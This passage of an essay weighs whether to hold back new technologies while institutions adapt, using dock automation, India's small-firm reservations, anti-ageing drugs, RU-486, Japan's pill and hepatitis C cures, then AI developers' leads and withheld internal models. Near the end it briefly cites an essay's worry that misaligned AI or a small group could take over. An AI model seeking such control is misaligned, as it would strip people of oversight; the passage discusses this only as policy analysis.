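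Employers soon needed fewer hours of labour for each ton of cargo. Paul Hartman, an economist who studied the agreement in the 1960s, found that much of the early improvement came from dropping the old rules rather than new machines. Meanwhile trade grew, partly because of the Vietnam War, and older dockworkers retired. The fund never had to top up weekly pay on a significant scale, and in 1966 the union shared out the unspent money.

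Dockworkers with only partial registration did not get the pay guarantee, and casual workers, who took whatever shifts were left over, had even less security. Fully registered workers gained only temporary protection. A second agreement, from 1966 to 1971, increased the retirement payments but dropped the pay guarantee, just as shipping containers were starting to replace much of the work of loading loose cargo. The dockworkers began a strike in 1971 that lasted more than four months in total, and they won a new pay guarantee.

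The contracts set out the terms of the deal, but its effect on jobs is harder to isolate because a trade boom made the transition much easier. Without the boom, the retirement payments would still have helped some workers leave, but the fund might have run out if trade had slumped in 1961.

### India's small-firm reservations

In 1967 the Indian government began to reserve certain products for small manufacturers. The list grew from 47 products to about 1,000 by the mid-1990s, including many kinds of clothing, shoes, toys and plastic goods. A firm counted as small if its investment in plant and machinery stayed below a ceiling. Around 2000, the ceiling for most products was 10 million rupees, or a little over $200,000. Large firms that already made a reserved product could continue, but the government capped their output. It made an exception for large firms that exported much of what they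 made.

The government hoped that small workshops would employ more people than large factories making the same goods. The ceiling kept out production methods that needed a lot of equipment, though it didn't ban any particular machine. It also discouraged small firms from buying better machines, because a firm that grew past the ceiling could no longer enter reserved markets. The policy protected workshop owners from larger competitors, and customers paid for the less efficient production.

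The government began removing products from the list in 1997, removed most of them over the next decade, and removed the last 20 in 2015. *In with the Big, Out with the Small* (2017), by Leslie Martin, Shanthi Nataraj and Ann Harrison, uses this gradual removal to study the policy. It first follows factories from 2000 to 2007 and compares those whose products had come off the list with those whose products were still on it. If both groups would otherwise have grown at similar rates, the difference in their growth shows the effect of ending the reservation.

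Martin, Nataraj and Harrison also compared districts, because a comparison of existing factories would miss jobs in new ones. Employment and wages grew faster in districts where a larger share of manufacturing workers had made products that later came off the list, which suggests that ending the reservations did not destroy jobs overall. Small, established producers of those goods tended to shrink, but larger and newer factories grew by more than enough to make up for it.

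This is the strongest evidence of the five cases, because it compares many places that went through the same national changes at the same time. But a factory that opens in one district may take customers from another, so the national gain in jobs could be smaller than the difference between districts suggests. India's economy was also growing quickly in those years, which would have made it easier for workers to find new jobs. And even in a district that gains jobs, some people, such as a 55-year-old workshop owner who loses the business, may never find anything as good.

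The study suggests that removing protection after more than thirty years increased employment, which undermines the main reason for the policy. The gradual removal probably helped workshop owners more than another decade of full protection would have, because owners who saw other products leave the list had a warning and could look for a different line of business.

### The Atlantic and Gulf coast docks

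Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have chosen to keep full automation out of their ports. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association struck for three days in October 2024, mainly over pay and automation. The six-year contract they approved in February 2025 runs until 30 September 2030. It raises basic pay from $39 an hour to about $63, and bars fully automated terminals and equipment that works without any human involvement. The previous contract, from 2018, also barred full automation.

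Employers may still introduce semi-automated equipment, such as cranes that stack containers by themselves but need a person for part of the job, if they first agree staffing and other terms with the union. Press reports in early 2025 said that employers would have to add a worker for each additional crane of this type. The contract therefore reduces what employers can save on labour by modernising.

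It is too soon to judge the effect on jobs, since the contract has been in force for less than two years. The delay might cost shippers less than expected. In a 2021 report, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Automation can still save terminal operators money on wages, so part of what the ban costs employers and their customers goes to dockworkers.

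The pay rise helps workers while the ban lasts, but it also gives employers a stronger reason to end it, which could make the next negotiation harder for the union. A job of 2,000 hours a year costs $78,000 in basic wages at $39 an hour and $126,000 at $63, so an employer who replaces that worker in 2030 will save $48,000 a year more than before. Poulett Thomson's side could have made the same point about a minimum wage for weavers.

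### Which delays gave people time that they used?

Only the Pacific coast agreement clearly helped workers to adapt. It paid older dockworkers to leave, and the union could limit how many people joined. If 4 per cent of a workforce leaves each year and nobody joins, it shrinks by a fifth in five and a half years without any dismissals. The employers who gained from mechanisation paid for the transition, so the public did not have to.

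The weavers had more time than the dockworkers. Edmund Cartwright patented his first power loom in 1785, fifty years before Parliament debated Maxwell's bill. But new people kept entering the trade. By one widely used estimate, the number of handloom weavers in the cotton industry rose from about 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in the 1820s, then fell to 43,000 by 1850. If the newcomers of the 1810s had known the trade would shrink and found other work, far fewer people would have needed help in the 1830s.

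India's reservations lasted nearly as long, and for their first thirty years they mostly preserved the old arrangement. Small firms could use the protection to save money or train staff, but a firm that built a large modern factory lost some of that protection. The policy also had no end date, whereas in Beraja and Zorzi's economic models the best tax on automation falls to about zero once displaced workers have had time to move.

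The Atlantic and Gulf contract may help workers adjust to automation, or it may only delay it. Its expiry date gives both sides a reason to prepare, and four years is long enough to fund early retirement and slow recruitment. But the ban requires neither, and the union could ask for another one in 2030. Cities that want to protect drivers' jobs from driverless cars have a similar choice. Portland's proposed retraining fee is closer to the Pacific coast example than Boston's proposed ban is.

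Bargaining power explains better than need which workers got help. The Pacific dockworkers could close every major port on their coast, so employers had good reason to pay them. The weavers worked in scattered cottages, and most of them couldn't vote. Manufacturers needed them less every year, and by the time their case reached Parliament they had little left to bargain with.

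## Should a medical breakthrough be held back because institutions are not ready?

Delaying a medical treatment is more serious than delaying a bookkeeping system, because patients may die before the treatment arrives, while businesses lose money. A drug that slowed ageing would be a hard test for the idea that developers should give society time to adapt, because almost everyone could benefit and many of the objections are social. Critics fear that only the rich would get it, pension schemes would run out of money, countries would become overcrowded and powerful people would never leave their posts.

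### What slower ageing is worth

Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, estimated how much Americans would pay to age more slowly. They began with the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from the money people accept for taking small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each demand an extra $1,150 for a job in which one of them will probably die. Together they receive $11.5 million for one death, and Scott and colleagues used that figure for the average adult aged 25 to 65.

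Scott and colleagues' model spreads this value over the years a person can expect to live. Distant years count for less, and so do years that the person may not reach or will probably spend in poor health. They then improved people's survival or health in the model and calculated how much the total value rose.

| Improvement | Value at age 20 | Value at age 40 | Value at age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
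| One more year of life, with health declining as fast as now | $141,500 | $199,400 | $257,700 |
| Slower ageing that adds one year of life | $262,600 | $333,900 | $378,500 |
| One more year of good health, with no longer life | $328,500 | $429,700 | $536,900 |

Older people value each improvement more because they will enjoy it sooner and are more likely to live long enough to do so. At every age in the table, an extra year of life without better health is worth less than half as much as an extra healthy year.

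Scott and colleagues estimate that slower ageing would be worth $37.6 trillion to Americans, including those not yet born, if it added one year to life expectancy, and $366.8 trillion if it added ten. At an interest rate of 2 per cent, delaying the ten-year gain by one year would cost roughly $7.2 trillion, a third of what the American economy produced in 2019.

These totals are rough. In the model, a one-year gain is worth $178,700 for a newborn and more at every older age reported. Applying even the newborn's figure to the roughly 325 million Americans alive in 2017 gives $58 trillion, but the article's total for them is $29.7 trillion. An earlier study valued 2.2 extra years at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51, about a third of what Scott and colleagues get on a similar basis. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* describes a 270-fold gap between the two studies,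 but it seems to have mistaken the $38 trillion for an annual figure.

Even if the true cost of delay were a tenth of the estimate, it would be $720 billion a year. But this figure is the value people place on their own lives, and a government can't use it to pay pensions.

### Pensions and overcrowding

Suppose people work from 25 to 65 and die at 85, so there are two workers for every pensioner. If a pension is half the average wage, each worker has to contribute a quarter of their pay. If a drug lets everyone live to 105 and they still retire at 65, there is only one worker per pensioner and the contribution doubles to half of pay. But if they retire at 78, the contribution stays at about a quarter, and they get 27 years of retirement instead of 20. This works only if the drug keeps people healthy enough to work in their seventies.

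Raising the pension age is politically difficult. France raised it from 62 to 64 in 2023 amid mass strikes, and parliament suspended the increase two years later. A developer that waited for every country to reform its pensions might never release a medical breakthrough.

Governments would still have a lot of time to adapt after the drug was released, because the population would age gradually. Someone who is 65 at release would not turn 105 for forty years. Insurers that had promised customers an income for life would have to recognise their expected losses at once, but they would pay most of the extra money decades later. By comparison, an automated bookkeeping system might replace most of a country's bookkeepers within four years.

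Population would also change slowly. About 3 million Americans die each year, so even a drug that prevented every death would add less than 1 per cent to the population annually.

In 2010 the demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova projected how Sweden's population would change if medicine defeated ageing. They started with the 2005 population of 9 million, broken down by age, and used death and birth rates to calculate how many people would survive and how many would be born each year. In their main scenario, the risk of death stopped rising at age 60, so half of all men would live past 134 and half of all women past 180. After a century, the population was only 22 per cent larger. *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, an essay by More in favour of life extension, summarises the other scenarios.

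| Scenario | Change in Sweden's population, 2005–2105 |
|---|---|
| No treatment | Falls by about a third |
| 10% of people stop ageing at 60 | −28% |
| 10% at first, then another 1% each year until only 5% refuse | −13.5% |
| Everyone stops ageing at 60 | +22% |
| Everyone grows biologically younger from 40 | +47% |

For comparison, Sweden's actual population grew by about 17 per cent between 2005 and 2023, mainly through immigration.

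*An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* explains that growth is slow because it depends mostly on births. If women have fewer than two children on average, the population approaches an upper limit even when people live extremely long lives. Suppose nobody died and each generation was nine-tenths the size of the one before. Starting with a generation of 3 million, the total population would reach about 20 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years, and would never pass 30 million. If each generation were a tenth larger than the last, the population would grow without limit.

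The Swedish result therefore depends on people continuing to have few children. A drug that also delayed menopause might lead some women to have a second family at 60. Gavrilov and Gavrilova said a projection for the whole world, where birth rates vary much more, would need a separate study.

Forecasts of overcrowding can also go out of date. In 2006 the Stanford biologist Shripad Tuljapurkar suggested that anti-ageing treatments could raise China's population to 1.8 billion instead of 1.5 billion (*World faces challenge as technologies lengthen life expectancies, biologist says*). China's population has since begun to shrink. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* gives a UN projection that it will fall from 1,426 million in 2021 to 1,327 million in 2050. If China had Japan's low death rates, it would still have 1,413 million people in 2050. Longer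 lives would help countries that worry about losing population.

In *Immortal ethics* (2004), the philosopher John Harris concluded that the consequences of life extension were challenging, but not daunting enough to justify regulation. If overcrowding became a problem, he would rather limit births than lifespans. He used the deliberately unpleasant term "generational cleansing" for the alternative, in which a society decides how long people may reasonably live and then makes sure they die to make room for others. Withholding a life-extending drug is less brutal than killing people who have already taken it, but it still means that someone who would have lived to 120 dies at 85.

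### Who would get the treatment?

The ethicists Martien Pijnenburg and Carlo Leget argued in 2007 that research aimed at extending the human lifespan is morally unacceptable. Their first reason was that it would be unjust, because people in the poorest countries already die decades earlier than people in the richest, and adding years to the longest lives would widen the gap. They also thought that people who wish for a longer life overlook how much their lives depend on relationships and confuse a long life with a meaningful one.

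The argument from justice is strongest when developing a life-extension drug uses money or scientists that would otherwise have helped people who die young. It is much weaker once the drug exists, because withholding it doesn't prevent those early deaths.

In *Collective suttee* (2004), the philosopher John K. Davis argued that it is probably unjustified to deny people life extension on the grounds that not everyone can have it. He called such a policy "collective suttee", after the Hindu custom of burning a widow on her husband's funeral pyre, because people who could have lived longer would have to die with everyone else. People who can't afford the treatment would bear some burdens when others live longer, but he thought these would probably be too small to justify taking decades or centuries of life from those who can afford it.

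Whether Davis is right depends partly on how many people get the treatment. Suppose 1 million people in a country of 100 million can buy 40 extra years each. A ban would deprive them of 40 million years of life. If we count everyone's losses equally, the ban is worthwhile only if the treatment would harm each of the other 99 million people at least as much as losing about five months of life would. Envy alone would rarely be that bad. But if only 100,000 people can afford the treatment, a harm to each other person equal to losing about 15 days of life is enough to justify a ban. So the case for a ban is stronger when the treatment goes to a tiny elite, especially if that elite can use its extra years to harm everyone else.

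Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, describes one such harm. Democracy requires citizens to accept less than they could get for themselves, because they recognise that other people's interests matter too. Blake thinks this is easier when rich and poor go through similar stages of life. If the rich could expect to live to 160 and the poor to 80, turning 50 would mean something different to each group, and the rich might come to see the poor as another sort of creature. Blake doesn't think this is a decisive reason to condemn life extension. His prediction is hard to test, although the richest 1 per cent of American men already live about 15 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent.

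Subsidies could reduce this harm without denying anyone treatment. In an essay for the World Economic Forum (2018), Davis argued that society should subsidise life extension as far as it can afford. He pointed out that nobody wants to ban organ transplants just because there are too few organs, since a ban would be levelling down. He added that slowing the technology might postpone the day when it becomes cheap enough for everyone, as television sets did.

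### Would longer lives be better?

Some objections to life extension would remain even if everyone had access to it and every pension scheme were solvent. Temkin (2008), in *Is living longer living better?*, concludes that we should favour living well over living longer, and continuing to have children over immortality. A society of people who never died might have to stop having children, and would then lose the new people and new beginnings each generation brings. Temkin therefore advises thinking long and hard before pursuing some kinds of longevity research.

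MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, compares two societies with the same total amount of life, but one has fewer people, who live longer. He sees no reason to think the longer-lived society is better, and so no justification for rich countries to spend health budgets on lengthening the normal lifespan. This argument is about public money, so it would not justify stopping a company from selling a treatment it developed at its own expense.

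Members of the public may disagree with MacLean. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 Britons. In it, 69 per cent preferred a population of 2 million people living 100 years to one of 64 million living 75 years, even though the larger population would have 24 times as many years of life in total. The preference for longer lives began to reverse at about 150 years. One small survey can't settle the question, but it suggests that many people would welcome moderate life extension and have doubts about immortality.

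A delay would not address Temkin's or MacLean's objections, which are to the society that would eventually result and have little to do with how fast it arrives. A developer who agreed with Temkin might work on keeping people healthy until 90 and never try to extend their lives to 300.

### Leaders who never leave

Davis lists dictators who live far too long and societies that become too conservative among the possible harms of life extension. Even in a democracy, longer lives could slow the replacement of people who hold office for life. If a court has nine judges who join at 50 and serve until they die at 80, a seat opens about every three years. If they live to 130, a seat opens only about every nine years, and a judge might spend 80 years on the court applying the views of their youth.

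Eighteen-year terms for judges would solve the problem, because a seat would open every two years however long the judges lived. Similar limits could apply to company directors and professors. Countries could adopt these rules long before any judge reached 130, so they don't need a developer to hold back the drug. Dictators are a harder problem because they can refuse term limits.

### The abortion pill in France

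No developer has yet had to decide whether to release a drug that defeats ageing, but companies and governments have held back other medical products partly for social reasons. RU-486, also called mifepristone, ends an early pregnancy without surgery. The French health minister, Claude Evin, approved it on 23 September 1988. *A Political History of RU-486* (Charo, 1991) recounts that the drug's manufacturer, Roussel Uclaf, expected protests to fade after the approval, but they grew. Opponents sent threats to the company's executives and their families. American groups threatened to boycott Roussel Uclaf's German parent company, Hoechst, which made a quarter of its $23 billion in sales in the United States.

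On 21 October Roussel's managers voted to withdraw the drug, and they told the press five days later. One employee explained that "public opinion is not ready for this product". But in a survey that month, 64 per cent of the French public supported the drug, and 56 per cent thought Roussel had violated women's rights by withdrawing it. The company seems to have worried more about a hostile minority, some of it abroad, than about what most French people could accept.

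Evin summoned Roussel's vice chairman. The French state owned 36 per cent of the company, and Evin warned that he could use this stake and special provisions of French law to transfer the patent to another firm. On 28 October, two days after announcing the withdrawal, Roussel agreed to put the drug back on the market. Evin said that once the government had approved RU-486, it became "the moral property of women, not just the property of the drug company".

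Some people suspected that Edouard Sakiz, Roussel's chairman, and Evin had planned the episode so that the government would take the blame. Both men denied it, though Sakiz said the order had helped the company. If they did plan it, Roussel had wanted to sell the drug all along and needed political cover.

France also adapted its rules to the new drug. In its reply to Colombani (1988), *Question écrite n° 7209*, the health ministry dated the formal marketing licence to 28 December and explained that only authorised hospitals could use RU-486. The existing one-week wait between requesting an abortion and having one still applied. These rules addressed some of the worries about misuse while letting women have the drug.

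Evin's order applied only in France. Roussel refused to license the drug in the United States, where women could not legally buy it until 2000. As late as the 1990s, Hoechst considered another boycott too great a risk, according to *Boycott threat forces French company to abandon RU486*. If the withdrawal had lasted, French women could still have had surgical abortions, but many women elsewhere had no safe alternative. Charo cites an estimate that about 200,000 women a year died from illegal abortions. RU-486 would have saved only some of them, since it required medical supervision and a second drug.

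The case differs from life extension because many opponents of RU-486 believed that the drug killed a human being every time it worked. For them, the harm was the drug's purpose, so no reform of hospitals or pensions could have removed it.

### The contraceptive pill in Japan

The United States approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, but Japan did not approve a low-dose pill for contraception until June 1999. Drug companies had applied in 1990, and the health ministry seemed close to agreeing in 1992, but it then postponed the decision because it feared that couples would stop using condoms and spread HIV. Like the American officials who worried about home HIV tests, the ministry was partly trying to protect users' partners.

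Other opponents said the pill would encourage promiscuity or reduce Japan's already low birth rate. In the late 1990s officials also considered whether hormones from the pill would pollute rivers. The political scientist Tiana Norgren has argued that doctors who earned money from abortions, and family planning groups that sold condoms, had their own reasons to resist the pill. In January 1999 the ministry approved the impotence drug Viagra after only about six months. Women's groups and the press complained about the contrast, and the ministry soon approved the pill.

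Meanwhile, Japanese women had more than 300,000 abortions a year. Some already used older, high-dose pills that doctors could prescribe for menstrual problems, so the policy denied them a version with fewer side effects.

The feared upheaval did not follow the pill's approval. Years later, only a few per cent of Japanese women used it, and condoms remained far more common. The long delay may have contributed to this low use, because a generation of women had heard mainly about the pill's dangers. Low use also means that earlier approval might have prevented fewer abortions than its supporters hoped. But it does not support the fear that Japanese society was too fragile for the pill, and the delay kept women who wanted the pill from using it for decades.

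### Hepatitis C cures in the United States

In December 2013 the FDA approved sofosbuvir, which the American company Gilead sold as Sovaldi. Combined with other drugs, it cured about nine in ten patients of hepatitis C, a virus that can destroy the liver. Gilead charged $84,000 for a 12-week course. Researchers estimated in 2014 that firms could manufacture a course for $68 to $136, excluding the cost of research and failed drugs.

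The price threatened the budgets of Medicaid, the state-run public insurance for poorer Americans. A Senate investigation found that Medicaid programmes spent about $1.3 billion on Sovaldi in 2014, before rebates, and treated fewer than 2.4 per cent of the roughly 700,000 members who had the virus. Treating all of them at the list price would have cost about $59 billion, more than a tenth of Medicaid's total spending that year.

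So states rationed the drug. A 2015 survey of the rules in 42 states found that about three-quarters paid only for patients with advanced liver scarring. In those states, a patient with a healthy liver had to wait for the virus to damage it before the state would pay for the cure. Half also required patients to stop using drugs or alcohol for some time first.

Access improved over the next few years as the federal government, courts and rival companies put pressure on states and on Gilead.

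| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The federal government warned states that their limits might be illegal |
| 2016 | A federal court ordered Washington state to stop refusing patients because their livers were not damaged enough |
| 2017 | The drug company AbbVie launched a competing cure at $26,400 |
| 2019 | Gilead began selling its own generic versions at $24,000 |
| 2019 | Louisiana agreed to pay a capped annual sum for as much of the drug as it needed |

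By the early 2020s, almost every state had dropped the rule about liver damage. About 840,000 Americans started treatment with the new drugs between 2014 and 2020. But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2023 that only about a third of people diagnosed with hepatitis C over the previous decade had been cured. Many had never been treated even after prices fell, so cost was only part of the problem.

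Egypt had one of the world's highest infection rates, and in 2014 its government negotiated a price of $900 a course. Local companies later made the drugs for much less, and the country treated millions of people. Egypt did this despite being far poorer than any American state, so the American budget crisis came from the price. States could have avoided most of the rationing by paying less per patient and treating more patients.

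Gilead's high price upset state budgets, whereas in the bookkeeping case a high price slows the disruption. Gilead did not set its price to protect anyone from disruption. The American insurance system made the problem worse. Medicaid had to pay for the cure immediately, but part of the saving from fewer liver transplants would come years later, when many patients had moved to Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65.

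### How medicine differs from automation

Delaying an automated bookkeeping system protects people who are easy to identify and harms people who are scattered. Delaying a cure usually does the reverse. When Medicaid refused to cover a patient's treatment in 2014, the patient was identifiable and their doctor could say what waiting would do to them, while the cost of treatment would have been spread over millions of taxpayers.

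Philosophers disagree about whether a death matters more when we know in advance who will die. A stronger reason to favour release is that nobody can compensate the dead. A government that neglects bookkeepers for three years can still pay them back later with interest, but it can't do that for someone who died of liver failure while waiting.

People can often change the institutions that medicine disrupts. Legislatures can raise pension ages, courts can adopt fixed terms and insurers can negotiate lower prices. These reforms are difficult, but no one loses as much from them as from an early death. Automation can require similar reforms, such as wage insurance, but money doesn't fully replace an occupation that someone spent thirty years learning.

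This difference depends on the product as well as the field. An AI that replaced radiologists would be a medical advance that put identifiable people out of work. A treatment that made healthy people slightly taller would also be a medical advance, but no one would die from going without it.

The case for release would be weakest if an ageing treatment kept dictators alive long before it reached ordinary people. Suppose a course costs $10 million and only a few specialised clinics can provide it, so for thirty years it reaches only a few thousand people, including several dictators. Delaying the treatment would then deprive relatively few people of extra years, while releasing it could leave hundreds of millions under the same rulers for another lifetime. Some of those citizens would die in prisons or wars. A limit on how long rulers may serve would solve the problem, but the rulers themselves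 would have to agree to it.

A dictator's death does not reliably end the dictatorship. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that their regimes usually survived them. But a regime that survives can still start to treat people better. The Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for nearly four decades after Stalin died in 1953, but within weeks of his death the government announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners.

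In that situation a developer should first try to refuse the rulers and treat everyone else. If the rulers could seize or copy the treatment once it was on sale, the developer would have a serious reason to keep it off the market for a time. The best use of that time would be to make the treatment cheaper, so that millions of other people could have it by the time the rulers did.

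## Can one developer's delay achieve anything?

A company that alone knew how to slow ageing could decide when the world got the treatment, but AI developers rarely have that much control. If the bookkeeping firm holds back its system for five years and a rival starts selling a similar one after four months, bookkeepers get only four extra months to prepare.

### How long is a lead?

Some rivals publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, so these rivals can't withdraw them later. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

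How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier varies with the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months for cybersecurity. A developer that wants to protect bookkeepers needs the figure for bookkeeping, which may differ.

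Other companies with closed models can be even closer behind. The Decoder reported that the top model on Epoch AI's capability index had changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, but no model since has led for much more than three months.

While a developer waits, AI keeps improving. The evaluation group METR measures this with a "time horizon", which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The table compares that pace with the 4 per cent of workers who leave a disrupted occupation each year in Lehr and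 Restrepo's pricing model.

| Length of lead | Bookkeepers who leave the trade, out of 100,000 | Growth in AI task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median stay at the top) | 540 | 1.4 times |
| 93 days (best open-weight model) | 1,020 | 1.8 times |
| 4 months (average open-weight lag) | 1,330 | 2.2 times |
| 7 months (top estimate for cybersecurity) | 2,330 | 3.9 times |
| 1 year (GPT-4) | 4,000 | 10 times |

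Even with a lead as long as GPT-4's, 96,000 bookkeepers would still be in the trade. Retraining as a nurse would take a bookkeeper two years or more. Many displaced workers never fully recover. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research from 1993 that found large and lasting earnings losses.

A delay of a few months is still worth something. If each bookkeeper would otherwise lose $30,000 a year in pay, a four-month delay would save each of them $10,000, which could pay for a course or clear a debt.

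Workers may also have more time than the table suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the forecasts implied that AI could handle tasks of 26.7 hours in September, while OpenAI's own data implied about 12 minutes. If ordinary office work is as messy as Naam thinks, occupations will disappear more slowly than benchmark scores suggest. But the difficulty of the work would provide that extra time, and one developer's delay would still add only a few months.

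### Why rivals release anyway

Rivals may release a product even if they also want to protect workers. Suppose two firms have each finished a bookkeeping system, and each would give up to $60 million in profit to keep bookkeepers employed for three more years. A firm that sold alone during those years would earn $100 million, while two competing sellers would earn $40 million each. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of the firms, in millions of dollars, counting its profit and the value it places on protecting the bookkeepers.

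| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| This firm waits | 60 | 0 |
| This firm releases | 100 | 40 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each firm gets 60 if both delay and 40 if both release. But whatever its rival does, a firm does better by releasing, so both release and get 40.

A law could change the result. If the government fined any firm $50 million for releasing early, a firm that released would gain $50 million if its rival waited and lose $10 million if its rival released. Waiting would then be better in both cases. A promise without a penalty would not work for these two firms, but it might if each valued the bookkeepers' protection at $120 million. Each would then want to wait as long as the other did, and they would need only a reliable way to check on each other. Competition law might prevent them from making such an agreement by themselves.

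Even a national law that bound every American developer would also leave foreign developers free to release their models. Employers could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the law would delay their access to a given level of general ability by about three months. A rule about how employers use AI would be harder to avoid, because employers would have to obey it wherever the model was made.

A firm with a lead can also finish its system, keep it ready and release it on the day a rival releases its own. The bookkeepers then get all the time that a lone developer can give them, and the firm loses only the profits from its lead. But those profits might have paid for the research that kept it ahead, so it may not be able to do this twice.

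### The employers' race

An employer that keeps its bookkeepers has to compete with others that have replaced theirs. Anna Tavis, a professor of human capital management at New York University, called this a prisoner's dilemma too (quoted in Dunham, 2026, *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's*). She said that only the government can regulate everyone at once, so for an employer, stopping alone "is basically surrender". In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year, which gives any employer that believes him little reason to hold back.

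Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe another reason employers might automate too much. People who lose their jobs buy less, so every firm in the industry loses sales. The employer that dismissed them keeps all the savings on wages but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

For example, suppose ten equal employers can each save $25,000 for every job they automate. Displaced workers recover half of their $60,000 pay elsewhere, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each lost job then costs the industry $15,000 in sales, and the employer that automated it bears $1,500 of that loss. Each further job is harder to automate, so the installation cost rises steadily from nothing for an employer's first job to $50,000 for its last.

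Acting alone, an employer automates until installation for the next job costs $25,000 − $1,500 = $23,500, which happens at 47 per cent of jobs. If the ten employers decided together to maximise their profits, they would count the full $15,000 and stop at an installation cost of $10,000, or 20 per cent of jobs. In general, the excess is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

where ℓ is the sales lost for each job, N is the number of employers and k is the installation cost of the last job. Here it is 15,000 × 0.9/50,000, or 27 percentage points. The excess makes the employers poorer as well as the workers, but none of them can gain by stopping early, since the others' dismissals would still reduce its sales.

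A tax of $13,500 on each automated job would bring automation back to 20 per cent. A basic income would not, because employers would still save as much by dismissing each worker. A tax on profits would not either. Retraining would partly help, because workers who find better jobs keep spending.

The example depends heavily on workers spending half their income on their own industry's products. If they spent 2 per cent, each lost job would cost the industry only $600 in sales, and the excess would be about one percentage point. Lost sales are therefore a weak reason to slow the automation of a single trade. They matter more if AI displaces people in most industries at once, because firms everywhere would then lose customers.

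A developer with a lead could solve this problem for the employers until a rival offered a lower price. If it added $13,500 to the price of its system, all ten would pay the same, and none would gain an advantage by automating faster.

### Using a system that nobody can buy

A company can keep a system off the market and still use it. The bookkeeping firm could refuse to sell its system, open an accounting practice that ran on it and undercut everyone else. Bookkeepers would lose their work anyway, and the firm would keep more of the gains. So a promise to withhold a capability to protect workers means little unless it also limits the company's own use of it.

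*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, mostly at the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined what could happen if companies kept their most capable AI for internal use. One of their fears was that a company could build up great economic power without the public or the government noticing, and so without the usual checks.

AI research is the most valuable internal use of a withheld model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and METR's guess that AI accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the old pace, a company that withheld a model for four months but used it for research would make as much progress as it used to make in eight. Its rivals, working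 with whatever was on sale, would probably make less. The company's lead would then grow, letting it protect workers for longer but also giving one company more power over everyone else.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell how far ahead the company was. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and could publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is reasonable, and the redactions may even slow the race. They also mean that a labour ministry planning for the next few years has to take much of the assessment on trust.

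### A larger jump later

If a company keeps improving its models while withholding them, the public eventually gets a much more capable system all at once. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on a blog of the AI Futures Project, concludes that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The author mainly worries that misaligned AI or a small group of people could take over, but also argues that a wide gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand AI and react to it. The author thinks giving access only to selected partners would not be enough, because a full release does more to show people what the models can do.

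The argument applies to jobs too. Suppose the public has models that can do a day's work unaided, and every developer holds back all improvements for a year while research continues. At METR's pace, the next release could handle ten days' work. An employer that would have moved staff from one kind of task to another over the year might instead find several kinds of task obsolete at once.

Employers need time to install any new system, so dismissals would be more spread out than the jump in the models' capabilities. The developers could also make the change more gradual for workers by releasing the intermediate versions one by one, a few months apart, but they would stay a year ahead of everyone else.

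The essay's author is "far from confident" and gives reasons against early release. It could help people who want to build weapons or break into computers. Perhaps the biggest drawback is that rivals can use a public model to speed up their own research or train their models on its answers. Releasing early therefore shortens the developer's lead, which reduces the time it could offer workers later.

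For models close to automating AI research, the author would prefer companies to release each model to the public before using it in their own research, which is the reverse of the usual order. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model for research, but that wait is much too short to reverse the order.

### Unrest as a political lever

Delay could also take pressure off politicians, who often act only when they can see people suffering. Sterri and Skjelbred take this idea much further in *Automation and Its Discontents*, an article in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. They want a long-lasting ban on research into the most advanced AI because they fear it could destroy humanity. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had suggested letting AI accidents happen and using them as warnings to win such a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred would use anger about lost jobs instead.

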